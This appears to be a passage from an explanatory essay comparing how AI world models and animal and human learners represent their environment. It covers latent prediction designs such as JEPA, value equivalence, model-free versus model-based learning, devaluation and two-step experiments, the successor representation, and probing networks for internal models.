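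If a decoder must redraw the current image exactly from a summary, the summary has to include the static. If the decoder may make errors, whether training keeps the static depends on how heavily the loss penalises them. Under the earlier loss, recording whether one number in the static is in the lighter or darker half of its range adds 0.69 nats to the loss and reduces the reconstruction error by only 0.03, so training leaves the static out. But that loss assumes typical errors as large as the whole range from black to white. If the decoder assumes errors a tenth as large, the loss weights squared error 100 times as heavily. Recording the same fact then reduces the reconstruction error by 3.1 nats, more than the 0.69 it adds, so training favours keeping it.

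Even an exact copy of the image may be insufficient for prediction, since it need not include how the robot got there. The demands on z lead to different summaries:

| What z must support | Static | Clock | Which of two identical-looking corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the current image exactly | Kept | Kept | May be lost |
| Predicting future images | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Predicting its own future features | Lost | May be kept | May be kept |
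| Predicting reward and value on one errand | Lost | Lost, unless the errand depends on the time | Kept if the errand depends on it |

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta, has popularised a design that predicts its own features and has no decoder, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA. According to Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, LeCun has raised more than $1 billion for a startup, AMI Labs, to build world models this way. The basic loss compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the image that actually follows:

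L = ‖pred(zₜ, aₜ) − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Here pred is the dynamics model, usually called the predictor. If the encoder included the static in z, the loss would rise because the predictor could not predict the next pattern of static. Leaving the static out does not raise the loss, because no decoder has to reconstruct it from z.

V-JEPA 2 learned from internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip. A version called V-JEPA 2-AC also takes a robot's actions into account and can plan with them. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

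*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller system, with 15 million weights. It encodes each image as 192 numbers. Given a picture of the goal, it plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which predicts features computed by a large pretrained image network. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position, but slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm.

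To see what the 192 numbers contained, Maes and colleagues trained a decoder on them without letting it affect the encoder. The decoder recovered the overall scene but missed some fine details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. They also measured the model's prediction error when an object suddenly moved elsewhere or changed colour. The error rose clearly after the sudden moves in all three environments, while the colour changes produced a weaker rise that was not statistically significant. The latent state therefore held a good deal of information about where things were, although the model was not trained to reconstruct images.

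### How features collapse

The loss above has a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the same latent state, the predictor can output that state every time, and the loss is zero. This is representational collapse. Designers have several ways to prevent it:

- They can take the target from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. Training does not directly adjust this copy to make its outputs easier to predict. V-JEPA 2 works this way.
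- They can add penalties for latent numbers that vary too little across images and for numbers that duplicate one another. A method called VICReg does both.
- They can require the latent states to follow a chosen distribution. LeWorldModel projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve in each.
- They can use a contrastive loss, which requires the predicted state to match the real next state better than it matches the encodings of other images.
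- They can keep a pretrained encoder fixed, as DINO-WM does. It cannot collapse, but it also cannot adapt to the task.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, offer a single explanation for some of these remedies. They analyse the start of training near the collapsed solution, where one effect makes each independent feature grow and another makes it shrink. The ratio of the two determines whether the feature survives. Changing the predictor's scale, the share of the input hidden during training, or the moving average shifts this ratio. Experiments with more than 800 configurations confirmed the predicted boundary between collapse and learning, though only on tabular data.

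LeWorldModel did worse than two rival systems in its simplest test environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that so few things vary there that the encoder struggles to spread its outputs over a 192-dimensional bell curve, as its training requires.

### Features that are too easy to predict

An encoder can avoid a constant output and still fail to keep the right information. Suppose the robot's encoder recorded only the clock. The model could predict the next reading almost perfectly, and the latent states would still vary because different recordings start at different times. But those states would contain no information about where the robot was.

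*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) demonstrated a failure of this kind with images of a moving dot. The background noise either changed with every frame or stayed fixed throughout a recording but differed between recordings. The researchers trained a probe to read the dot's position from the latent states. With changing noise, the joint-embedding models did at least as well as a model that reconstructed pixels. With fixed noise they failed, while the reconstruction model still worked unless the noise was much brighter than the dot. An encoder that copies the fixed noise has no prediction error, and its outputs vary enough to satisfy VICReg's penalties.

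The weakness has persisted in newer methods. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found it in two contrastive designs. It explains that slow noise differs between recordings, so the model can use it to tell them apart, and persists within each recording, so it is easy to predict. *H-JEPA* (2026) calls the extreme case slow-feature collapse, in which the latent state stays constant throughout each recording. The paper notes that its analysis cannot separate a predictably moving object, such as a clock, from the fixed background.

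*H-JEPA* adds a task called inverse dynamics, in which a network must infer the robot's action from two successive latent states. The clock doesn't help with this, so the encoder has to keep some information about the robot's movement. In the moving-dot experiments, inverse dynamics located the dot well under every kind of noise. It failed when additional dots carried useful information, because it captured only what the agent controlled. The camera robot's latent state might likewise leave out a person walking down the corridor.

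### Keeping only what fixes reward and value

MuZero, a DeepMind program that achieved state-of-the-art results in chess, Go and Atari games, is much more selective. It has an encoder and a latent dynamics model, but its loss covers only the reward, the policy and the value, which is the total future reward it expects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the predicted transitions have no target of their own. The latent state can change in any way that produces the right reward, policy and value.

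Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defines when such a model is good enough. The definition uses the Bellman update, which estimates what a state is worth from what the next states are worth:

(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here π is the policy, r is the expected reward, γ is the discount on future reward, and v is a function that assigns a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of such functions if they give the same updates for every combination of policy and function from those sets.

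Suppose moving forward takes the robot to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. For its current errand, the kitchen is worth 2 and the hall 8, so the average is 5. A model that always predicts the library, which is also worth 5, gets the average right even though it predicts the wrong room every time. If its rewards are also right, the model is value equivalent for this errand. On another errand, the kitchen is worth 9, the hall 1 and the library 3, so the true average is still 5 but the model predicts 3.

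Adding policies and value functions leaves fewer equivalent models, and in the limit only the true transition probabilities remain. Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it to represent what it needs for planning. A much smaller model can be enough if its range of uses is narrow. Similarly, a network trained on a board game may keep only enough of the position to list the legal moves.

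*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates this idea to MuZero through a version that requires correct long-run values rather than correct single updates. Under a mild smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that models in the largest such class that guarantees optimal planning must give correct values for every deterministic policy. With 400 states and four actions, the robot has 4⁴⁰⁰ such policies. A model fitted to only one may be wrong about the better plans the robot is looking for.

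### The dispute over predicting pixels

Whether a world model must predict images in full and whether it should have a compact state are separate questions. According to *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025), LeCun objects that learning by reconstruction is intractable and forces the model to predict irrelevant details.

If a person in a corridor might step left or right, for example, a decoder trained on squared error does best by drawing a faint figure on both sides, which the camera will never record. A model that assigns a probability to each possible image avoids this blur, but it has to account for every pattern of camera noise as well as both movements. A model that predicts features instead of pixels can ignore the noise, but it still needs a way to represent two possible futures.

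The basic joint-embedding design predicts a single latent state, so it cannot assign probabilities to different possible states. Xing and colleagues make this objection and add that feeding latent predictions back into the model accumulates errors, just as generating images does. *VJEPA* (2026) responds to the first problem with a joint-embedding model that predicts probabilities for latent states, which brings it closer to belief states and predictive state representations. *From Generation to Simulation* says this approach, known as variational JEPA, has so far been verified only in theory and toy experiments.

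In their main reply, which concerns training, Xing and colleagues prove that a constant encoder minimises the basic latent loss. They also prove that with a decoder and varied images, some other encoder always does better than a constant one. Their proof leaves out the safeguards that working systems add. LeWorldModel, for example, trains stably with one extra term in its loss. Still, the failures with fixed noise support their broader concern that a latent loss can fall without the model learning the dynamics that matter.

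They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the latent loss is at most the pixel loss plus ε, where ε is the error from decoding a latent state and encoding the result again. A model can therefore have a low latent loss and still make large errors about the image. LeCun's supporters could accept this, because the design is meant to ignore errors about static. The disagreement is over whether the ignored errors include important ones, and one cannot tell from the latent loss alone.

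LeCun's objection is strongest against autoencoders that must reconstruct their input image. Xing and colleagues defend a different loss, in which the model predicts the next image from the current latent state and the action. Static in the current image doesn't help predict the next one, so this loss doesn't reward storing it. But a pixel loss can still make the model use capacity on the clock and the wallpaper pattern, because they help predict the next image.

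Xing and colleagues argue that a model should learn from pixels, though they do not insist that it reason in them. Lower layers would handle fine detail, and higher layers would use more abstract representations. Keeping a decoder also has a practical benefit. Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Live Science that predicting in latent space is more efficient and makes it easier to ignore irrelevant things, but that people can debug a model more easily if they can look at its predictions.

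### Experiments that compare the designs

Theory suggests that the better target depends on the data. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives exact solutions for linear networks that learn from altered copies of the same data. Reconstruction was preferable when the irrelevant features were weak, and joint embedding when they were strong. On badly corrupted images, two joint-embedding methods were much more robust than a reconstruction method. These results concern single images, so they do not directly show which design predicts better over time.

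*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a world model on planning tasks in which an agent steers a simulated point by accelerating it. Both received the point's position and velocity mixed with irrelevant features and random noise. One predicted future latent states and the other predicted the future input, using the same network architecture for prediction. They performed about equally well on short, easy tasks, but the latent version did better with more noise and longer plans, most clearly when reaching the goal took about 25 planning decisions.

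Part of this advantage may come from the planner, because the input version also scored its plans by their distance from the goal in the full input, including the noise. Cui and colleagues' theory is another reason for caution. In it, a larger latent state loses less information about the effects of actions but needs more data to learn, so an intermediate size is best.

Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, compared encoders by training probes to infer a robot arm's actions from their features. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average:

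| Encoder | What it learned to predict | R² before fine-tuning | R² after fine-tuning on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Features of hidden parts of videos | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Pixels of hidden parts of videos | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Features of still images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-1 tokenizer | Pixels of the image it receives | −0.36 | −0.29 |

The autoencoders produced some of the sharpest images but the worst action predictions, so image quality is a poor guide to how useful a latent state is for control. But VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, came close to V-JEPA 2. In a separate comparison with matched fine-tuning, VideoMAE scored 0.83 and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.86. Learning from video seems to matter more here than avoiding pixel prediction. The encoders also differ in data and architecture, and Yeom and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the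 effect of the training objective.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) kept the architecture fixed and changed the training objective. Its first experiment resembles the screen of static, since each observation contains two numbers that change with the agent's actions and 100 numbers of fresh random noise. An encoder trained to reconstruct the observation had latent states as hard to predict as the raw data. An encoder trained only on a contrastive prediction task kept the two useful numbers and lost most of the noise. An encoder trained on both tasks reconstructed the observation nearly as well as the first encoder, and the error in predicting its next latent state was almost 50 times smaller than the first encoder's.

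They then fine-tuned an image autoencoder on videos of robot arms and trained a video model on its latent states. At equal reconstruction quality, adding latent prediction to the autoencoder's training reduced the video model's pixel error by 3% on familiar robot setups and 14% on unfamiliar ones. Adding prediction of future pixels barely helped. But the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach that reconstruction quality with latent prediction as with reconstruction alone.

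To lessen this problem, Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame as well as the latent state. The decoder can copy the unchanging background from that frame, so the latent state mainly has to carry what changes. With this decoder and equal training, the video model's error on unfamiliar setups and in long rollouts was 15–24% lower than with the standard method.

The researchers also had three robot policies act inside each video model and compared their success rates there with their real-world success rates. When the model generated images in only two steps, the correlation between the two rose from 0.21 with the standard method to 0.67 with latent prediction. With ten steps it rose from 0.51 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. These experiments show that one system can have a predictable latent state and still produce detailed images, but they cover robot manipulation,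 not navigation or games.

### What each design loses when the goal changes

Suppose the robot's usual errand is to reach the charger, and someone then asks it to be at reception by six o'clock. A model trained to redraw images has probably kept the clock if the clock is large enough in the image, and a predictively sufficient model must have kept it. A joint-embedding model may or may not have. A value-equivalent model trained only on the old errand does not need to encode the time, and may give ten o'clock and six o'clock the same latent state. If it does, a new policy that uses that state cannot distinguish the two times, so the encoder must be retrained on new experience.

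A redrawing model has a different weakness, because it summarises the current image. If the robot's new errand is to return to the room it came from, that summary may not contain the information it needs.

Predictive summaries can lose facts that did not matter in the recorded data. Suppose the screen shows a new random code each second, and typing the current one opens a door. If nobody typed a code while the robot was recording, the codes don't help predict what comes next in the recordings, and a bottleneck fitted to them discards the codes. A summary would have to keep the current code to predict the results of every possible action, but the training data contain only some actions.

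Joint-embedding models can fail at planning when their features omit a detail that the task depends on. If the goal image differs from the current scene only in the angle of the gripper, and the encoder does not represent that angle, the two latent states are the same and the planner treats the goal as already reached. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) adds that planning also depends on how the latent states are arranged. If two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together in latent space, a planner may treat the robot as nearly at its goal even though the only route goes around the building.

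## Specialised associations and how they differ from a world model

A specialised association maps inputs to outputs for a single task without using a reusable model of the environment. It can still be complicated, since it may take a full camera image as input and require millions of weights to compute.

A lookup table is the simplest specialised association. It lists an output for each of a set of inputs and gives no output for any other. A reflex, such as blinking at a puff of air, works in much the same way, although it usually comes from evolution rather than the animal's own learning. A habit is a response that an animal has come to associate with a situation through repetition, and it can persist after the animal stops wanting the result. An image classifier maps pixels to a label such as "dog". It is more than a lookup table because it can label photographs unlike any in its training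 data, but it doesn't have to predict what the dog will do next.

*Convergence Towards World-Models*, an online essay on why learning systems might develop world models, fits most of these into one scheme. It describes a heuristic as a condition on some part of the environment, plus an action to take if the condition fails. A reflex's condition concerns only the present observation, while an image classifier infers something that the pixels only indicate. Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot, ran on a chain of such rules, though its designers wrote them by hand.

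Agents that learn from reward often use stored action values. Each value is an estimate of how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest value.

### How reward builds stored values

Model-free learning can build these numbers from experience without recording where any action leads. One common rule, called Q-learning, makes this adjustment after every move:

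Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ discounts future reward. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. Ideally the agent would wait and add up all the reward that follows. Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that this is usually impossible, so the method uses the stored value of the next step in place of the rewards still to come. This general approach is called temporal-difference learning.

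Suppose the charger is at the end of a corridor ten moves long and gives a reward of 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot's first trip raises only the value of the last move, to 0.5. The second trip raises the value of the move before it to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the value of the last move to 0.75. The value of the first move stays at 0 until the tenth trip. Some versions pass part of each error back along the route, which shortens the delay.

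After many trips, the first move's value approaches 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The agent can use this number to choose the move over a worse one, but the number does not record what the reward was or which cells lie on the way. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls this caching, because the agent stores a summary of long-run value and discards the outcomes behind it.

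### 400 entries or 10,000

The trade-off is easiest to quantify if the robot in the 100-cell building no longer has to turn and can move one cell north, east, south or west. Its state is then just the cell it occupies. We also assume that an encoder already works out the cell from the camera image, since a robot with stored moves and a robot with a model both need one.

Suppose a robot can make four moves from each of 100 cells. A transition table records where each move leads, which takes 100 × 4 = 400 entries. The table is a small dynamics model, and it doesn't depend on the robot's destination. A robot without the table can store the best move from each cell, which takes 100 entries for one destination and 100 × 100 = 10,000 for all of them.

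For a single destination, the stored moves take 200 bits, at two bits per move, and the stored cell numbers take 2,800, at seven bits each. The two sizes are equal at 14 destinations, and the moves for all 100 destinations take 20,000 bits. Stored action values take even more space, because the robot needs 400 of them for every destination.

The transition table does not contain a route, so the robot has to search for one. It can mark every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination. There are about a million sequences of ten moves, but they all end in one of 100 cells. The robot needs to examine each cell only once, so it looks up at most 400 entries. With the stored moves, it needs one lookup per step. The difference hardly matters in a building this small, but it grows with the number of states.

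Now suppose a wall divides the building into west and east halves, with a door at its north end and another at its south. Someone locks the north door. Two transitions change, one on each side of the door, because a move through it now leaves the robot where it was. Between 450 and 2,350 of the 10,000 stored moves also become wrong, depending on which of several equally short routes the robot stored. The stored moves do not record which routes used the door, so the robot cannot identify the wrong ones without extra information. With the transition table, it only needs to discover that the door is locked and plan again.

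The two designs also need different amounts of experience. If every move always has the same result, the robot can fill the whole transition table by trying each one once, even before it has a destination. In the corridor, a robot with a transition table learns the entire route in one trip, whereas the Q-learner needs ten trips before the reward affects its first move. Daw, Niv and Dayan found the same pattern when they simulated a planner and a temporal-difference learner. Both began with equal uncertainty about the value of each action, but the planner's uncertainty fell sooner because each experience immediately affected its estimates for every state.

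World models and stored moves also fail differently. An error in the transition table affects every plan that uses that entry, and one correction repairs them all. Errors in stored moves are separate for each destination, so from the same cell the robot might find the kitchen but get stuck on the way to the library. Researchers suspect that the "bags of heuristics" in language models fail in a similar way. Zhu describes another failure in policies that copy demonstrations, where a small mistake takes the robot into a situation that the demonstrations seldom covered and it is then likely to make a larger one. An agent that relies on a model can instead exploit the model's errors, as in the Doom experiment.

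### Latent learning

Psychologists debated these alternatives in the first half of the twentieth century. Stimulus–response theorists held that a rat in a maze learns connections between what it senses and what it does. They often compared this to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Edward Tolman argued that the rat instead forms something like a map of the maze.

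Tolman and Honzik tested this in 1930. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* summarises the experiment, in which each rat ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, while another found none until day 11. On day 12, after a single rewarded run, the second group did as well as the first.

After ten days without food in the maze, a simple Q-learner's values would still have been 0, and one reward would then have raised only the value of the last move. A version that passes credit back along the whole route would have strengthened the wrong turns of day 11 along with the right ones. The rats must therefore have learned something about the maze before food made it useful. Psychologists call this latent learning. Dolan and Dayan point out that finding one's way may depend on special-purpose mechanisms for geometry, so the rats need not have had a general ability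 to model the world.

Latent learning also occurs outside mazes. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. Later, when the rats lacked salt and the lever no longer delivered anything, those that had earned the salt solution pressed more because they had learned about the salt before they needed it.

In a human version by Gläscher and colleagues, which the same review describes, people first learned which choices led to which situations. The experimenters then told them how much each situation was worth. People chose sensibly straight away, which they could only do by combining the two pieces of information. But the influence of planning soon declined, although nothing had contradicted their model of the task.

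### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts because of the result it expects. The experimenter trains the animal to perform an action for food, makes the food unpleasant to it in a separate setting, and then checks whether the animal still performs the action. The experimenter gives no food during this test, so the animal cannot learn from it that the action now produces something unpleasant.

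Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others, the controls, averse to the free food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from illness caused by an injection of lithium chloride (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). In the test, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls, although the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

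A stored value for lever pressing would not have changed, because no rat had pressed the lever and then received a pellet it disliked. The rats evidently knew something about what pressing produced and combined it with the food's new value.

According to Daw, Niv and Dayan's review of rat experiments, moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while extensively trained ones continue as before. This effect of long training disappears if rats can perform two different actions for two different foods. It also seems weaker for actions close to the reward, such as entering the compartment where the food arrives. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets ate fewer of them but, out of habit, still pressed as much as healthy controls when no pellets arrived. They pressed less than the controls when presses did deliver pellets.

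The test does not cleanly separate models from habits. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain for sucrose solution, half in that order and half in the reverse. Rats that became ill right after training later performed the second action less than rats that became ill six hours after training, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action. If the rats had looked ahead through a single model of the task, the drop in value should have affected both actions at once. Balleine and colleagues propose that the taste of the changed reward controls the earlier action, while cues associated with the food control the later one.

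An animal can also fail the test without having a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that the animal may have the relevant knowledge but retrieve it inaccurately or fail to turn it into behaviour.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that repeats a similar test on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a first pair of new symbols 70% of the time and to a second pair 30% of the time. For symbol B, the percentages are reversed. The person then chooses a symbol from that pair and may win money. The chance of winning with each of the four symbols drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn.

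Trials are informative when someone chooses A, reaches pair 2 by the less likely route, and wins. Simple reinforcement makes A more attractive because the win followed that choice. A planner raises its estimate of B more than its estimate of A, because B leads to pair 2 more often. If the win raises the estimated value of pair 2 from 0.5 to 0.6 and pair 1 stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so the planner should switch to B.

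Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. On average they repeated a first choice more often after a win, but the effect depended on whether the route had been common or rare. The researchers then fitted a mixture of a planner and a temporal-difference learner to each person's choices. The median weight on the planner was 39%, but it varied widely between people. More surprisingly, brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, also reflected the planner's predictions. It did so more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based.

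Later work gives reason to doubt the 39% figure. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave people more detailed instructions and found that they chose mainly by planning, with little or no simple model-free influence. The instructions used a story about magic carpets that, according to *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, explains every element and transition of the task. Hare and Feher da Silva also simulated agents that always plan but misunderstand the rules, and the standard analysis wrongly classified them as mixtures of planning and model-free learning. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they report ample evidence that real participants misunderstand the task.

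Even good instructions do not remove every association. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalysed data from a story-based version of the task whose instructions explained that a symbol's position on the screen did not affect reward. After a win, people were still more likely to choose the same position again, whereas someone planning with the correct model would have ignored position.

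The two-step task can also make some model-free strategies look like planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed this in simulations and found that seemingly harmless changes to the task can cause it. People may also have had little reason to plan, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning earned little extra reward in the original version. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, even the healthy participants showed no signs of model-based planning in the two-step task. But in Four-in-a-Row, a richer board game used in the same study, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage searched less deeply than the other participants.

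Together, the experiments give good evidence that people can use a model of a task and that reward also creates associations they have no use for. They do not establish a fixed ratio between the two. The 39% figure depends on the assumption that each person combines one correct model with one particular model-free rule.

### Arbitration by uncertainty

If a brain has both a planner and a store of values, it needs a way to choose which one controls an action. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that each system estimates how uncertain it is about the action's value, and that the brain uses the value from the more certain system.

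The two systems' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The planner uses data efficiently, but the theory assumes that each step of search adds some error. The stored values need almost no computation, but they update slowly with experience. Because the task might change at any time, old experience gradually loses its relevance, so neither system's estimates ever become completely certain.

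In the simulations, the planner controlled the lever press at first and the stored values took over after long training. Entering the food compartment takes one fewer step to evaluate, so the planner kept control of it. With two actions and two foods, each action received a smaller share of the experience, which hurt the stored values more than the planner. The proposal therefore accounts for when rats stay sensitive to devaluation and when they stop.

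The effects of brain damage in rats fit the idea of two systems. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex become insensitive even after moderate training. But the search error in the theory was assumed, not measured, and the simulations were meant to reproduce the pattern of the results rather than exact numbers. The striatal signal in the two-step study also suggests that the systems are less separate than the simulations assume. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to regulate the two kinds of control, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between them.

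### The successor representation

Some systems store a prediction and yet cannot plan step by step. The successor representation records, for each state, how often the agent will visit every other state if it continues to follow its present policy:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, so M(s, s′) is an expected number of visits in which later visits count for less. If r(s′) is the reward for being in state s′, the value of a state is:

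V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′)

Suppose the robot always goes from the hall through the kitchen to the library, where its trip ends. With γ at 0.9, the hall's entries are 1 for itself, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.81 for the library. If the only reward is 1 in the library, the hall is worth 0.81. If the reward moves to the kitchen, the robot can update the hall's value to 0.9 as soon as it learns of the move, without making another trip.

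The robot can learn M by temporal-difference learning, predicting visits instead of reward, so a model-free learning rule can produce behaviour that passes the devaluation test. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that the dorsomedial striatum holds values computed from M and the dorsolateral striatum holds ordinary stored values, which would explain why damage to the two areas has opposite effects. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence that an animal represents consequences, but it does not show that the animal works through them one step at a time.

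The difference shows when someone locks the door between the kitchen and the library. M still predicts that the robot will get from the hall to the library. The robot has to find the door locked, and may then need several more trips to correct the entries for the hall. M also depends on the old policy. If the robot has always turned left at a junction, the junction's entries for rooms it could reach only by turning right are 0, so a reward in one of those rooms adds nothing to the junction's value.

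For the 100-cell building, the options compare as follows:

| What the robot stores | Entries | After the destination moves | After a door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves for one destination | 100 | Learns new moves | Relearns an unknown number of moves |
| Action values for one destination | 400 | Learns new values | Relearns an unknown number of values |
| Successor representation | 10,000, or 40,000 with a separate row for each move | Recalculates values at once, but for its old policy | Relearns every affected prediction |
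| Transition table | 400 | Searches for a new route | Changes two entries and searches again |

By the definition used here, the successor representation is at best a partial world model. It predicts future states and can be used with many reward functions. But it cannot predict what the robot will see after turning right and going forward twice, because it adds up visits to states over time and assumes a single policy.

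### Trained intuition and distilled plans

A chess master often recognises a good move at a glance. *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes this as a heuristic that matches a pattern of moves to a memorised reply. The pattern can include moves the opponent has yet to make, so this specialised association may depend on a model of the game for its input. The essay also allows for a heuristic that searches only the chess part of a world model, so a model can be narrow too.

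A change in the rules would affect the master's intuition and calculation differently. If a tournament banned castling, in which the king and a rook both move in one turn, the master could leave it out of their calculations from the first game. But their sense of which positions are safe would still come from years of games with castling, and would probably take many new games to adjust.

Distillation, which trains a policy to reproduce a planner's choices, is harder to classify. In the 100-cell building, a search from one cell can find the best first move to every destination. Searching from all 100 cells consults at most 40,000 entries in total and produces all 10,000 best moves. Suppose one robot then keeps its transition table and another deletes it. Both follow the same stored moves, so they behave identically until the north door locks. The first robot can then correct two entries and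 recompute its moves without taking a step. The second has to relearn its moves from experience, even though they originally came from a perfect model.

DreamerV3 is like the first robot because its dynamics model remains available for training the actor further. Dyna, an older method, works on the same principle, training stored values on simulated experience. Daw, Gershman and colleagues suggest that the brain may do something similar, with a planner's predictions training a habit system that can later act without planning. Dolan and Dayan cite an experiment whose participants behaved as though this had happened. They also describe bursts of hippocampal activity that replay recent routes while rats rest or sleep, which some researchers interpret as a model training stored values.

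An agent can have a world model without consulting it when choosing an action. For example, it can act out of habit and later use its model to revise the habit.

### Is a world model itself a set of associations?

The distinction between specialised associations and a world model seems to disappear when one examines what a model contains. *Convergence Towards World-Models* defines world models as "sets of statistical correlations across input-data". The transition table supports this description, since it is a lookup table from a cell and a move to another cell. Zhu makes the related point that a policy and a dynamics model both follow from one joint distribution over actions and observations. A single network could learn the two together.

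The essay adds that even crude learning by reward conveys information about the environment. In the corridor, each extra move before the charger multiplies the stored value by 0.9, so a value of 0.81 for a move implies that the charger is two moves further away than it would be at a value of 1. But the robot can draw that conclusion only if it already knows the reward and the discount, and the value still does not identify the cells on the way. Someone may be able to extract information from a system that the system itself cannot use for another task.

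The objection is correct that a world model is made of associations, but these associations connect a state and an action to the next state, so the result of one can be the input to the next. The robot can therefore chain the 400 entries of the transition table into routes it has never travelled. It cannot chain stored moves such as "in cell 37, go east" on their own, because they do not specify which cell lies to the east. The transition entries also contain no destination, so the robot can use the same entries for every errand.

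A single learned part either predicts what follows from an action or gives an output for one task, so the difference is one of kind. A whole agent can have a world model to a greater or lesser degree, because it can have predictions for some rooms and stored moves for others, or predictions that hold only under its usual policy. Dolan and Dayan describe model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum. Hare and Feher da Silva argue that the simple dichotomy cannot explain how people behave even in the two-step task, since people form many different models of the task.

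An agent's place on this scale depends on how many new goals, changes in the environment and unfamiliar sequences of actions it can handle without further experience of them. A transition table for one building scores well while the robot stays in that building, but it doesn't help the robot in the building next door.

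## Testing for a world model: board games and street maps

A transition table is easy to recognise as a model because we can read its entries. A trained network's weights are unlabelled, so researchers have to test whether it contains a model of its environment. Some tests examine the network's internal activity and others examine only its outputs, and the two kinds can give opposite results for the same network.

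### Reading the state from inside a network

Li and colleagues set out criteria for the first kind of test in their 2025 paper. They split a network into a first part, which turns observations into internal activity, and a second part, which turns that activity into an output. The internal activity contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified description of the world from it:

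g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

- w is the actual situation, such as the camera robot standing somewhere in its building.
- α(w) is what the sensors record of it, such as the camera images.
- f₁ is the first part of the network, so f₁(α(w)) is the internal activity.
- g is the probe, the simple function that reads the activity.
- φ(w) is the simplified description, such as the robot's column and row.

The equation holds if the probe gives the same column and row that a person would read from a floor plan. In practice, it only has to hold approximately.

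Both g and φ must be simple, or the definition would cover almost everything. If the internal activity still contained the whole image, a powerful enough probe could compute the robot's position by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. Researchers therefore often use a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums.

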